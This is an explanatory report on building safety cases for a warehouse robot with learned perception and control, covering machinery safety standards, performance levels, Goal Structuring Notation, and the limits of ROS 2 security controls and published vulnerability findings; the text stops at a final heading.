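# Safety cases for robots with learned components, and what security certification contributes to them

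## What are safety functions, security controls and safety cases?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. In many industries, developers have to write one and get reviewers to accept it. This is harder for a modern robot because it runs on networked software that an attacker may be able to reach, and it increasingly acts on the output of models trained on data. Security certificates address the risk of attack. It is a separate question how much they help show that the risk of injury is acceptable.

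One example is a wheeled robot with an arm that fetches boxes in a warehouse where people also walk. It runs ROS 2 (Robot Operating System 2), a widely used open-source framework for robot software. Its cameras feed a person detector trained on example images. A second trained model, the policy, turns camera images and joint positions into movements of the base and the arm together. A separate laser scanner, mounted low on the base, monitors the floor around the robot. The scanner is safety-rated, meaning its maker designed it to protect people and had that design assessed. It is wired to a safety controller, a small dedicated computer that can cut power to the drives without relying on ROS 2.

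### Safety and security

Safety is freedom from unacceptable risk of harm, and security is protection against deliberate interference. *Safety of machinery* (ISO 12100, 2010), the general standard for designing safe machines, limits harm to physical injury and damage to health, leaving out property, domestic animals and the environment. By that definition, the warehouse robot causes harm if it drives over someone's foot but not if it drives over a carton of glasses.

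A security control is a measure that keeps an attacker out of a system or limits what they can do inside it. Authentication checks who is sending a message, access control restricts what each sender may do, and encryption hides the content from eavesdroppers. SROS2, the set of ROS 2 security tools, offers all three.

An accident and an attack can cause the same injury. Suppose a worker reaches in to free a jammed box and the arm starts to move. ISO's list of possible causes of an unexpected start-up includes a start command that results from a failure in the control system or from an external influence on it. A short circuit, a programming error or an intruder on the warehouse network could each produce that command and crush the worker's hand. In 2022, Deng, Xu and colleagues reported in *On the (In)Security of Secure ROS2* that one malicious robot in a group protected by SROS2 could mislead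 the others into crashing. They tested the attack in simulation and on physical robots, and the maintainers of ROS 2 acknowledged the flaws and adopted mitigations.

Harm can also occur without a broken part or an intruder if the policy, working exactly as trained, mistakes the worker's sleeve for packaging.

### From hazard to safety function

A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as the moving arm. Risk combines the probability of the harm with its severity. A risk assessment under ISO 12100 begins with the limits of the machine, which include its intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as workers riding on the base. The designer then identifies the hazards, estimates the risk of each and judges whether it needs reducing. The designer assumes that a hazard will eventually hurt someone unless someone addresses it.

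Assessors commonly estimate the probability of harm by looking at how often people are exposed, how likely the dangerous event is and whether a person could get out of the way, according to *Machine Safety*, a university course text (Lundteigen, 2026). If the risk is too high, the designer follows a fixed order of remedies, first trying to remove the hazard by changing the machine, for instance with a slower or lighter arm. Guards and protective devices come next, and warnings and training last. A new edition of ISO 12100 will eventually replace the 2010 one. A draft went out for public comment in the summer of 2026, with a closing date of 14 September, according to *Safety of machinery* (2026), a notice from the German standards body DIN.

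Many protective devices work through a safety function, which ISO defines as a function of the machine whose failure can immediately increase the risk. Stopping when someone comes too close is a safety function, but reading barcodes is not, because a robot that cannot read them is useless but no more dangerous.

Apfeld, Hauke and Otto (2015) complain in *The SISTEMA Cookbook 6*, a guide from the German accident insurers' research institute, that even standards still contain incomplete and misleading definitions of safety functions. They recommend asking what event triggers the function, what reaction follows and which part of the machine presents the hazard. In their example of a lathe with a safety door, the first definition is "Opening the door stops all movements". The final one specifies a controlled stop of one named axis, in automatic mode, within 800 milliseconds of the opening of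 one named door, with about six such openings expected per hour.

A comparable definition for the warehouse robot would be that, in automatic mode, when a person enters the scanner's protective field, the safety controller cuts power to the wheel drives and the base stops within a stated time. The time matters because the robot keeps rolling after the person enters the field. At 1.5 metres per second, it travels 30 centimetres during a 0.2-second delay in the scanner and controller, before braking starts, so the protective field has to reach further than that.

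Cutting the power is an attractive way to make a machine safe because a power failure usually leaves it in the same safe state. An arm holding a heavy box is an exception, because gravity can pull it down once the power is off. DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), the German accident insurers' summary of the main standard for safety functions, therefore includes behaviour on loss of energy among the things a designer must specify, and gives additional mechanical brakes as an example.

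Every safety function is a chain of input, logic and output. Here the scanner is the input, the safety controller is the logic, and the switches that interrupt the drive current are the output. The trained person detector is not part of this chain.

### Performance levels and the dangerous failure rate

ISO 13849-1 (*Safety of machinery*, current edition 2023) grades the reliability of safety functions by performance level (PL), from a (the least reliable) to e. The risk assessment determines which level a function such as the stop needs, and the designer must then show that the whole chain achieves it.

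Each level corresponds to a range of dangerous failure rates. BSI (2023), the British standards body, explains that a dangerous failure prevents the safety function from operating when needed, or makes it less likely to operate. The rate is the average number of such failures per hour, abbreviated as PFH, or as PFHd in older texts, with no technical difference. The table below uses Lundteigen's ranges, and its last column converts them into years for a single machine that runs continuously.

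| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between dangerous failures |
|---|---|---|
| a | at least 10⁻⁵, below 10⁻⁴ | about 1 to 11 years |
| b | at least 3 × 10⁻⁶, below 10⁻⁵ | about 11 to 38 years |
| c | at least 10⁻⁶, below 3 × 10⁻⁶ | about 38 to 114 years |
| d | at least 10⁻⁷, below 10⁻⁶ | about 114 to 1,140 years |
| e | at least 10⁻⁸, below 10⁻⁷ | about 1,140 to 11,400 years |

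A thousand robots running day and night accumulate 8.76 million hours a year. At PL d, that fleet would have roughly one to nine dangerous failures of the function a year. Most of these need not injure anyone, since a switch that sticks at night in an empty aisle also counts as a dangerous failure. The stuck switch leads to an accident only if a person steps in front of the robot before someone notices the fault.

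Engineers normally calculate the rate by adding the rates of the parts. With invented figures, a scanner at 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, a controller at 0.1 × 10⁻⁷ and output switches at 0.4 × 10⁻⁷ give 2 × 10⁻⁷, which is inside the range for PL d. Every further component raises the sum, which is why Apfeld and colleagues warn that a safety function defined to include too many parts can miss its required level. The function must also meet the standard's requirements for circuit structure, fault detection and the avoidance of design errors.

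This arithmetic suits relays and valves, which wear out, but it suits software badly, because a program's bugs are present from the first day. ISO 12100 defines a failure as the end of an item's ability to do its job, with a note that the concept does not apply to items consisting only of software. ISO 13849-1 accordingly treats safety-related software mainly through rules on how people specify, write and test it, and DGUV points out that none of those rules is specific to artificial intelligence. ISO notes that security problems can affect safety functions, but ISO 13849-1 provides no specific security measures, so a PL d rating is not evidence that the stop would survive an attack.

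### Nodes, topics and learned components

Unlike the scanner's short wired chain, the rest of the robot's software consists of many separate programs, called nodes. *Basic Concepts*, in the ROS 2 documentation, describes ROS 2 as middleware, the layer that passes messages between nodes. Nodes exchange messages through topics, which are shared names to which some nodes publish data and others subscribe. On the warehouse robot, a camera node publishes images. The person detector subscribes to the images and publishes the positions of the people it finds. The policy subscribes to both the images and the positions and publishes movement commands, which the nodes that run the wheels and the arm receive.

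ROS 2's *Topics* explains that subscribers generally ignore which publisher sent the data, although they can find out. An engineer can therefore replace one person detector with another without changing anything else. Without security controls, an intruder's program can publish on the same topic just as easily.

ROS 2 also enforces the type of each field in a message, so a field defined as a whole number always contains one. The core message types have firm conventions for what the values mean, such as giving rotation speeds in radians per second, but no automatic mechanism checks that publishers follow them. The middleware doesn't check the data against the actual warehouse either. If a message puts a worker four metres away when she is standing one metre away, it still has the right type, and ROS 2 will deliver it.

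Such a message might come from a learned component, a part of the software whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules. McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024), in *The Safety of Autonomy*, describe training as exposing a computer system to data that provide experience of a task, so that nobody directly defines the objective. The system then performs the task on data it has not seen before. An inspector can read the safety controller's rule, "if the field is interrupted, cut the power". The person detector has no such rule for a crouching figure in a dark jacket, so the inspector has to find out by other means how it responds to one.

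McDermid and colleagues divide the work of an autonomous machine into sensing, understanding, deciding and acting. This division separates mistakes about the robot's surroundings from mistakes about what to do. If the detector misses a worker, the robot may injure them even though its policy responds sensibly to what the detector reported. But the policy could also swing the arm into a worker whose position was reported correctly, which even a perfect detector would not prevent.

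### Claims, argument and evidence

A safety case has to bring all of this together. The Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British association, maintains the most relevant notation, and SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines an argument as a connected series of claims intended to establish an overall claim. The claims at the bottom rest on evidence. In Goal Structuring Notation, or GSN, a claim is a "goal" and a reference to a piece of evidence is a "solution". A very small argument for the warehouse robot might look like this:

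- Goal G1: The robot is acceptably safe for people walking in the aisles.
- Goal G2: The base stops before it reaches a person who enters the scanner's field.
- Solution Sn1: Report on stopping tests at full speed and full load.

In the diagram, the goals are rectangles and the solution is a circle, with an arrow from G1 to G2 and another from G2 to Sn1. The first arrow represents the claim that G2 is enough to establish G1, and the second represents the claim that the test report is enough to establish G2.

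A reviewer should reject the first arrow, because the arm can strike someone's shoulder while the base stands still, making G2 true and G1 false. The author could repair the argument with a "strategy", GSN's term for a stated line of reasoning, such as arguing over each identified hazard in turn. The arm would then get its own goal. The author would also have to record the "context", here the list of hazards and a description of the aisles, and the assumption that the list contains every credible hazard. The second arrow is also open to question if the tests took place on a dry floor and a leaking forklift wets the floor of the warehouse. The notation helps a reader see where to object, but SCSC acknowledges that it only documents an argument and does not establish that the argument is true.

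Security cases, which justify the security properties of a system, can use the same notation. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) uses it for autonomous machines, and adopts a definition that requires a safety case to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid" for a given application and environment.

A certificate of conformity is narrower than a safety case. It records an assessor's finding that a product meets the requirements of a named standard. A manufacturer can also issue its own declaration of conformity, in which, Lundteigen explains, an authorised person in the company signs that the machine complies with the relevant regulations and lists the standards used. In both cases, the committee that wrote the standard decided in advance what must be shown, generally without this particular robot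 or building in mind. Whoever writes a safety case also has to decide what must be shown, and defend that decision. McDermid and colleagues describe a humanoid robot that might be physically the same in a retirement home and in a factory, although the hazards and precautions differ.

Certificates can still serve as evidence in a safety case. A certificate showing that the warehouse robot's scanner meets PL d would help support G2, but the controller and output switches would need separate evidence, and the certificate would not support the claim about the arm. A certificate for the arm under ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots, would cover more. Someone would still have to argue that what the assessor examined matches the robot as it works in this warehouse, with this detector and policy installed.

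## What do the security controls in ROS 2 protect?

The security controls in ROS 2 protect messages sent between programs. They do much less to protect the programs, the computer they run on, or the sensors they use.

The controls come from DDS Security, an extension of DDS (Data Distribution Service), the messaging standard that ROS 2 uses by default to find nodes and deliver messages between them. SROS2 enables and configures DDS Security, which assigns permissions to "participants" rather than to individual nodes. Each running process normally corresponds to one participant (Lee, Kim et al., *The Three Dimensions of ROS 2 Middleware*, 2026). Most robots run one node per process, but a developer can load several nodes into the same process, and those nodes then share a participant and its permissions.

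### Certificates, permissions and encryption

DDS Security has five types of plugin, or replaceable module: authentication, access control, cryptography, logging and data tagging. ROS 2 uses only the first three. According to *ROS 2 DDS-Security integration* (Fazzari, 2019), the ROS 2 project's design document, this is because the standard makes logging and data tagging optional, so not every DDS product supports them. Deng and colleagues point out that the lack of logging makes it hard to identify the culprit after a failure.

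Participants first authenticate each other. Each has a private key and a certificate that ties the matching public key to a name. A certificate authority, typically the robot's owner using the SROS2 tools, signs the certificate. Each participant checks the signature on the other's certificate. Each must also answer a challenge that only the holder of the private key can answer, so a copied certificate is not enough to pass. The two participants then agree on a shared secret, which they use to set up encryption.

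Access control relies on two signed files. The governance file sets the rules for a whole group of participants, such as whether unauthenticated participants may join and what to encrypt. The permissions file lists the topics to which one named participant may publish or subscribe. Editing either file invalidates its signature. *SROS2* (Mayoral-Vilches, White and colleagues, 2022) shows part of a governance file that its tools generate. This file's rules bar unauthenticated participants, apply access control to reading and writing on every topic, and require the data to be encrypted.

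The cryptography plugin uses AES-GCM, a standard method of authenticated encryption. The sender scrambles the message and attaches a short code computed from the message and a secret key. If someone changes the message on the way, the code no longer matches and the receiver rejects the message.

### Enclaves and default settings

SROS2 groups keys, certificates and signed files into folders called enclaves, and the engineer tells each process which enclave to use. An enclave can cover a single process, a robot or a whole fleet. Using fewer enclaves is less work, but every node in an enclave gets all of the enclave's permissions.

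According to Fazzari's document, last revised in 2020, a master switch controls all the security features in ROS 2 and is off by default. Turning it on still leaves ROS 2 in permissive mode, in which it starts a process without security if it cannot find the process's security files. In strict mode, it refuses to start such a process. Blanco Romero's 2024/2025 master's thesis, *Enhancing Communication Security in ROS 2*, describes the same two modes.

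Permissive mode can hide a complete loss of security. Secured participants do not communicate with unsecured ones, so if only the policy's files were missing, the warehouse robot would stand still and someone would investigate. But if an update deleted the whole folder of enclaves, every process would start without security and communicate normally, and the robot would pass a test drive. A safety case that relies on SROS2 therefore needs evidence of the security settings on the delivered robot, including that strict mode is on.

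### Permissions for the warehouse robot

Suppose the engineer wants only the motion planner to publish velocity commands, the messages that tell the wheels how fast to turn. On the warehouse robot, the learned policy does the motion planner's job. With one enclave per node, the permissions would read roughly as follows:

- The camera node may publish images.
- The person detector may subscribe to images and publish the positions of people.
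- The policy may subscribe to images and positions, and publish velocity commands and arm commands.
- The wheel node may subscribe to velocity commands.
- The arm node may subscribe to arm commands.
- Everything else is forbidden.

The policy is the only publisher of velocity commands because no other component's permissions file grants that right, so a reviewer has to read all the files, not just the policy's. A wildcard that let a diagnostic tool publish on any topic would let it publish velocity commands too. Loading the person detector and the policy into the same process to save computing time would also let the detector publish them, because it would then share the policy's permissions.

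SROS2 can draft these permissions by recording which nodes use which topics on a running robot. Mayoral-Vilches, White and colleagues tried this on a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled research robot, with widely used navigation software. The recording is a snapshot, so it easily misses brief requests between nodes. Developers then have to restart the robot with access control on, see what it blocks and add the missing permissions. Unneeded permissions are harder to notice because they don't make anything fail. For example, if a test program happens to be publishing velocity commands during the recording, the draft will permit it to do so.

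Even a correct set of permissions stops only some attacks:

| Attack on the warehouse robot | Does DDS Security stop it? |
|---|---|
| An intruder's laptop on the network publishes velocity commands | Yes, because the laptop has no valid certificate |
| The laptop alters a genuine velocity command on its way | Yes, because the wheel node rejects the altered message |
| The laptop records the camera images | Yes, although the intruder can still see when messages pass and how large they are |
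| An intruder takes over the camera node and publishes velocity commands from it | Yes, if the intruder cannot get hold of the policy's enclave |
| An intruder takes over the policy node | No, because the policy is authorised to publish any velocity |
| An intruder gains full control of the operating system | No, because the intruder can read the private keys or replace the nodes |
| Someone installs altered firmware in a motor controller | No, because the firmware acts after the command has left ROS 2 |
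| Someone deceives the camera with a printed picture or a bright light | No, because the camera node sends the misleading image with a genuine certificate |
| Someone blocks or delays the network traffic | No, because encryption cannot make a message arrive |

In *Vulnerability Analysis of Cross-Layer Attacks on ROS 2*, Ryu, Lee and Park tested whether an ordinary computer without keys could interfere with network traffic. With SROS2 off, the attacker could read and alter messages. With SROS2 on, the attacker could not alter message contents but could still delay messages or cut them off, and ROS 2 did not detect the interference.

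The danger of a lost velocity command depends on how the developer wrote the wheel node. If the node repeats the last command until a new one arrives, the robot keeps driving. If the node stops the wheels after half a second of silence, a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second covers 75 centimetres before it starts to brake. DDS lets a developer set a deadline for messages, but Lee and colleagues note that this setting signals a problem but does not enforce anything. The developer still has to program the stop. The laser scanner's stop would work in either case, because it does not use ROS 2.

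### Flaws in SROS2

Deng and colleagues found the attacks they demonstrated in 2022 by systematically checking SROS2's design. ROS 2 has more than 500,000 lines of code, so they first reduced the part that handles communication to 23 key functions and described these in a formal model. They then took six requirements from the ROS 2 project's threat model, including one that a participant's right to publish must always match what the system's owner has declared. Finally, they used a model checker, a program that explores the states a model can reach, to search for sequences of events that would violate a requirement.

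They assumed that the owner had configured everything correctly and that nobody could forge a certificate or break the encryption. The attacker was an insider who fully controlled one robot in the group, including its valid certificate. Under those assumptions they found four flaws, which were present in all three ROS 2 versions they examined:

- Withdrawing a permission did not invalidate the old signed file that had granted it.
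- DDS loaded permissions only when a participant started, so a participant that kept running also kept its old permissions.
- A default setting signed some protocol messages without encrypting them, which revealed which participants were communicating.
- Permissions files in official example projects contained details about other nodes that their holders did not need.

The first two flaws let a robot keep permissions its owner had revoked. In a simulated airport, a cleaning robot kept access to doors in areas where it no longer worked and closed them in front of other robots. On a simulated campus, false position reports made the fleet's controller plan a route from the wrong starting point, and the robot following that route hit an obstacle.

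Deng and colleagues repeated the attacks on three physical TurtleBot3 robots in a warehouse scenario. The attacked robot crashed into walls and other robots when its own obstacle avoidance was off. With obstacle avoidance on, it stopped working instead, because the commands from the fleet's controller contradicted what its sensors detected. The obstacle avoidance was ordinary software, not a certified safety function, but it prevented the collisions even though the security flaws remained.

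To mitigate the first flaw, the maintainers updated the development version's documentation with instructions for revoking certificates by hand. No complete automatic fix existed when Deng and colleagues published. The study may also have missed other flaws. Its model had only two nodes and two topics, and its method aimed to report only real violations, not to find all of them. It did not look for programming errors inside individual functions.

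*Investigating Security Threats in Multi-Tenant ROS 2 Systems* (Xia, Gao and Shi, 2025) examined robots that run software from several parties. Of the 54 open-source ROS 2 projects in its sample, 45 used packages from outside developers. It found that SROS2 ties an enclave to a node's name and not to a particular program, so a different program that obtains the enclave's files and uses an accepted name gets the same permissions. A program's restrictions also did not reliably extend to other programs it started. The table's answer about the camera node therefore holds only if the operating system keeps that node away from the policy's files, because SROS2 does not.

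Xia and colleagues also criticised how coarse the permissions are. A program with permission to publish on a topic can send any content, and subscribers cannot reliably tell who sent a message. In a simulation with Autoware, an open-source package for driverless cars, false position data on a shared topic moved the car's estimated location far from its real one. The bridge between ROS 2 and the older ROS 1 was another weakness, because ROS 1 has no comparable protection and messages that entered there could reach protected ROS 2 topics. The ROS 2 maintainers acknowledged these concerns and discussed them at a project meeting.

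### Flaws in DDS itself

SROS2 also depends on the DDS software underneath it. *A Security Analysis of the Data Distribution Service (DDS) Protocol* (Maggi, Vosseler and colleagues) reported 13 vulnerabilities, made public in November 2021, in six DDS products. Five were errors in handling malformed network messages, which could crash or stall a participant. Four were errors in reading configuration files.

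The remaining four came from one weakness in the standard. Participants have to find each other before they can authenticate each other, and the standard required them to answer announcements whose origin they could not verify. An attacker could therefore use them to direct unwanted traffic at a third party, amounting to between 2 and 33 times what the attacker sent, depending on the product. DDS Security did not protect this exchange. The suppliers reduced the problem, but Maggi and colleagues thought a full fix would require changing the standard.

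Maggi and colleagues listed all 13 vulnerabilities as affecting ROS 2, but a given robot has only the flaws of the DDS product and version it runs. Suppliers had patched most of the programming errors, but two in GurumDDS remained unpatched at the time. A reviewer therefore needs the name and version of the DDS product as well as the permissions files. Network exposure also matters, because DDS is not meant to be reachable from the internet, yet 643 hosts answered when they sent discovery messages across it.

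### The cost of encryption

Developers sometimes leave security off because they expect it to slow the robot down. The measured overhead varies with the set-up. Deng and colleagues ran navigation and exploration software on TurtleBots, which used 42.5% and 45.2% of the processor without security, and found no significant increase in processor use with SROS2 on. In a benchmark in *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025), the mean delay was 4.19 times higher than without security, but that set-up combined DDS Security with a virtual private network, which encrypts the traffic a second time.

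Message size explains part of the variation. *Real-Time Patient Monitoring with Heterogeneous Systems Using DDS-Based Communication* (2026), which concerns hospital equipment and not robots, attributes the extra delay for small messages to the fixed time needed to encrypt and check each one. Sending messages in batches spreads that time across them. Velocity commands consist of only a few numbers, so this delay would affect them, but they should not wait for a batch to fill.

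The absolute delay can still be harmless. Deng and colleagues proposed an additional encryption scheme that added about 4 milliseconds to each message. At 1.5 metres per second, the warehouse robot travels 6 millimetres in that time. An engineer should measure the longest delays on the robot under full load, because a single late command can matter even when the average delay is short.

### Security under Zenoh

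DDS remains the default middleware in ROS 2, but Lee and colleagues report that the project has given Zenoh its highest level of support since the Kilted Kaiju release in 2025. Zenoh is a newer middleware designed to cope with unreliable networks such as wireless links.

A robot that switches to Zenoh no longer uses DDS Security. Blanco Romero explains that Zenoh relies mainly on TLS, the protocol that also secures websites. In the basic TLS configuration only the server proves its identity, while in the mutual configuration both sides do, which is closer to DDS Security. TLS protects a connection but does not determine which topics a node may use, so the engineer has to restrict those separately. Many ROS 2 systems with Zenoh also use a router to forward messages, and the router needs protection too because TLS connections end there.

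The evidence collected for DDS would therefore not carry over. Even switching between DDS products needs checking. Blanco Romero reports that secure communication between different suppliers' products is unsupported, although Fazzari expected the chosen plugins to make the security features work across suppliers.

### Weaknesses outside the middleware

Recent assessments of commercial robots have found many weaknesses that a permissions file could not fix. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) describes a teardown of a G1, a humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree. The robot ran ROS 2 Foxy, for which support had ended in May 2023, more than two years before the assessment. Unitree had encrypted the configuration files in two layers, but one layer used the same key on every G1. The analysis did not break the other layer, which was tied to the individual robot's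 hardware.

Mayoral-Vilches works for Alias Robotics, a robot security company, and so has a commercial interest in the subject. The assessment is critical, but it also calls the G1's security architecture probably the most elaborate seen in a commercial robot. It credits the G1 with having no secrets built into its software, which the shared key contradicts.

Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025) also report, in the shorter *Cybersecurity AI*, that DDS messages inside the robot were unencrypted. SROS2 could have encrypted them, but it would not have fixed the most serious flaw, which was in the Bluetooth service for setting up the robot's Wi-Fi. The service did not properly check its input, so an attacker within Bluetooth range could gain full control of the robot's computer. The flaw affected several Unitree humanoids and four-legged robots.

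The G1 also sent reports to outside servers every five minutes without notifying its operator. The reports that the three researchers captured contained battery data, joint temperatures and the robot's orientation. The researchers suspected that the robot could also send sound and video, but did not confirm it. Their case studies cover surveillance and attacks on other computers, not dangerous movements, so the studies show that an intruder could get in but not that the intruder could injure someone. The researchers informed Unitree before publishing.

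The survey *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) also lists several significant vulnerabilities, disclosed in October 2025, in a robot from a manufacturer other than Unitree that military forces use to guard perimeters. The survey found no disclosed vulnerabilities in another commercial robot, but it also found no published independent audit, so the absence of known flaws is weak evidence that the robot is secure.

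## What do robot safety standards require?

Robot safety standards require certain safety functions, such as a protective stop, and evidence that each one is reliable enough. The applicable standard depends on what the robot does, where it works and who can come near it. Industrial robots have the most detailed rules, in the two parts of ISO 10218, which ISO revised in February 2025.

### The robot and its application

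ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* (2025) covers the arm, its controller and the device for programming it. It treats these as an incomplete machine because the arm needs a tool, a program and a place to work before it can do a task. The maker must show that the arm is mechanically sound and that its safety functions work, and measure its stopping time and distance.

ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025) covers the robot application (the robot with its tool, workpieces and task program) and the robot cell (the application with its safeguards). Nelson Shea (2025), who led the ISO group that revised the standard and works for the robot maker Universal Robots, writes in *Warning! Explicit Content* that a cell doesn't need a fence if scanners, light curtains or the arm's own safety functions protect people well enough. She warns that factories which buy equipment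 and assemble it themselves may not realise that Part 2 applies to them. Whoever integrates the cell has to follow it, which includes writing a handbook for the whole cell.

The same model of arm might place foam cushions in one factory and carry knives in another, so its maker cannot show that every application is safe. For a similar reason, the 2025 edition avoids the term "collaborative robot". ISO uses "collaborative" only for applications in which the robot and a person do part of the work in the same safeguarded space.

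ISO 10218 applies in warehouses as long as the public stays out. It also covers arms on mobile bases, but not the hazards of the base's movement. For the warehouse robot, it therefore covers the arm hitting someone's shoulder but not the wheels running over a foot.

### Class I and Class II robots

Part 1 now divides industrial robots into two classes. Ferraro, Freda and Pera (2025), in *New standards for industrial robots*, explain that a Class I robot has to meet all of these limits:

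- The moving parts of the arm weigh no more than 10 kilograms.
- The tool cannot move faster than 250 millimetres per second.
- The arm cannot press with a force greater than 50 newtons, roughly the weight of 5 kilograms.

A robot that exceeds any of the limits is Class II. The limits apply to what the arm is physically capable of, so an arm that can exert more than 50 newtons is Class II even if a safety function restricts it to 50. If the arm's base moves, the base counts towards the weight, so most mobile robots, including the warehouse robot, are Class II.

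The force limit draws on experiments at the University of Mainz that measured when pressure starts to hurt. A force of 50 newtons is below the pain threshold for every part of the body tested. Spread over half a square centimetre, it produces a pressure of 100 newtons per square centimetre, also below the threshold. Ferraro and colleagues, who worked from the final draft, noticed that it gave the area as half a square centimetre in one place and one square centimetre in another, and asked for clarification.

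Safety functions need at least PL b on a Class I robot and PL d on a Class II robot. The 2011 edition required PL d for all industrial robots, along with a circuit structure in which a single fault cannot disable the safety function. The new edition accepts a simpler structure if the function's dangerous failure rate is below 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. For a thousand robots running day and night, that means fewer than four dangerous failures of the function a year.

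A weak arm can still hold a dangerous tool. Suppose a Class I arm carries a hot glue nozzle, the integrator's risk assessment requires PL c, and the safety function has to stop both the arm, at PL b, and the nozzle, at PL c. If the integrator doesn't know the individual failure rates, the combination achieves at most PL b. To reach PL c, the integrator then needs an arm with better safety functions or a separate protective device.

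### Performance levels for the application

Part 2 gives default performance levels for the safety functions of the finished application. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, an article by a member of the standards committee, lists PL c for the emergency stop and PL d for the protective stop, for example. The protective stop needs the higher level because it has to work automatically whenever a person comes too close, while the emergency stop depends on someone noticing the danger and pressing a button.

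An integrator can depart from a default by carrying out and documenting a more thorough risk assessment. KAN, the German occupational safety body, had argued for this flexibility in *Revision of EN ISO 10218, Safety requirements for industrial robots*, because one fixed level does not suit every application. Sources differ on whether the defaults are binding. IBF Solutions describes the annex that contains them as informative, but IDEC, a maker of safety components, lists Part 2's annex on the performance of safety functions as normative, meaning it is part of the requirements. In either case, an integrator who chooses a lower level should keep the risk assessment.

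### Evidence for hardware

The designer usually follows ISO 13849-1 to show that a safety function achieves its performance level. The designer first chooses a category, which describes the structure of the circuit. Categories B and 1 have a single channel, so one fault can disable the function. Category 2 adds regular automatic tests. Category 3 keeps the function working after any single fault, normally by using two channels, and category 4 adds protection against faults that accumulate.

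The designer then estimates how long each channel will last before it fails dangerously. For parts that wear out, such as switches, the manufacturer reports how many operations it takes for 10% of a sample to fail dangerously. Under the standard, the designer divides this number by one tenth of the operations per year to get the part's mean time to dangerous failure. In an invented example, a switch rated at one million operations that opens 96,000 times a year has a mean time of about 104 years.

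Diagnostic coverage is the share of dangerous failures that the system detects by itself. If the warehouse robot has two switches in series, the safety controller can check after each stop that both have opened. If one sticks, the other still cuts the power, and the controller can keep the robot from restarting. Two switches help much less if the same overheated cabinet disables both, so the designer also has to score the precautions against common causes of failure.

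The category, the mean time to dangerous failure and the diagnostic coverage together determine the performance level (PL). Ferraro and colleagues point out that a robot built to category B can reach at most PL b, and one built to category 1 at most PL c, however good the parts are. With enough diagnostic coverage and long-lasting parts, category 2 can reach PL d and category 3 can reach PL e. The result must then be validated, partly by introducing faults on purpose, such as disconnecting one of the scanner's two output wires.

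Makers of scanners and safety controllers often instead use IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems. It grades functions by safety integrity level (SIL), and SIL 2 corresponds to PL d. The integrator can take each part's failure rate from the maker's data sheet.

### Evidence for written software

ISO 13849-1 and IEC 61508-3 (the software part of IEC 61508) both use a software development sequence called the V-model. Engineers specify what the software must do, design its structure, divide it into modules and write the code. They then test the modules, the assembled program and the complete safety function, each against the document from the matching design stage.

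For the safety controller, a reviewer can start with the requirement "if the field is interrupted, cut the power", find the module that implements it, read the code and look up the test. The reviewer can also work backwards from each line of code to its purpose.

IEC 61508-3 recommends stricter techniques at higher safety integrity levels (SILs). At SIL 2 it highly recommends tests that together execute every statement in the program, and at SIL 3 tests that also follow every branch. A line that no test has executed is a specific gap that someone can investigate, though full coverage does not prove that the program is correct.

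### Mobile, service and self-balancing robots

Other robots come under separate standards, several of them unfinished:

| Standard | Robots covered | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 3691-4 | Driverless industrial trucks | Published, current edition 2023 |
| R15.08 | Industrial mobile robots, in the US | Published, Part 1 in 2020 and Part 2 in 2023 |
| ISO 26058-1 | Industrial mobile robots | Working draft |
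| ISO 13482 | Service robots | 2014 edition published, new edition awaiting final approval in September 2026 |
| UL 3300 | Service, education and entertainment robots, in the US and Canada | Published |
| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial robots that balance actively | Committee draft in June 2026 |

ISO 3691-4 requires PL d for the function that detects people in a driverless truck's path. R15.08 has a category for mobile bases with arms, which fits the warehouse robot. The first part of R15.08 is for the robot's maker and the second is for the integrator, much like ISO 10218. The planned ISO 26058-1 would set international requirements for industrial mobile robots, but it would exclude driverless trucks, which ISO covers under ISO 3691-4, and self-balancing robots, which it assigns to ISO 25785-1.

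ISO wrote the 2014 edition of ISO 13482 for personal care robots, when there was little experience with service robots. BSI explains that the market has since split into many types of robot, each with its own hazards. The new edition, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, covers both personal and commercial service robots and accounts for physical contact with people. UL 3300 has a similar scope in North America and includes consumer robots.

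Robots that balance actively need their own rules because they can fall over. Cutting the power stops the warehouse robot, but it can make a two-legged robot fall onto the person the stop was meant to protect. The draft standard ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, covers robots that balance actively, whether they have legs or wheels. Novanta, a component maker that takes part in the drafting, says in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* that work began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable. That would mean publication in about mid-2028. Until then, companies that use two-legged robots bear the risk of injury from falls, according to AgriTechTomorrow's *International robotic safety conference 2025* (2026).

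ISO 10218-1 can apply to the arms of a humanoid in a factory, but it excludes the hazards of walking. The same humanoid may come under a different standard if it works as a service robot, so a buyer has to define the job before choosing a standard. That advice comes from a guide summarised in Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026), which examined five ISO texts on humanoid and legged robots and found that none had been published.

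The finding was slightly out of date when the summary appeared on 21 September, because the five apparently included a standard on legged locomotion that ISO had just published. 吴 (2026), in *中国牵头制定！全球首个腿式机器人国际标准发布*, reported its publication on 1 September. The standard provides tests of how well legged robots handle stairs, slopes and obstacles, but ISO described the final draft as "not intended for the verification or validation of safety requirements", so it does not fill the gap.

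China has approved six national standards for humanoids, which take effect on 1 April 2027. They also deal largely with performance. The Beijing Daily (北京日报) article *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026) reports that a humanoid must succeed in at least 90% of attempts to grasp a rigid object with one arm. A one-in-ten failure rate may be good enough for picking up a cup, but it would make a protective stop useless. The standards only recommend a maximum speed of 0.5 metres per second near people, though the article calls it a safety red line.

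### Who issues certificates

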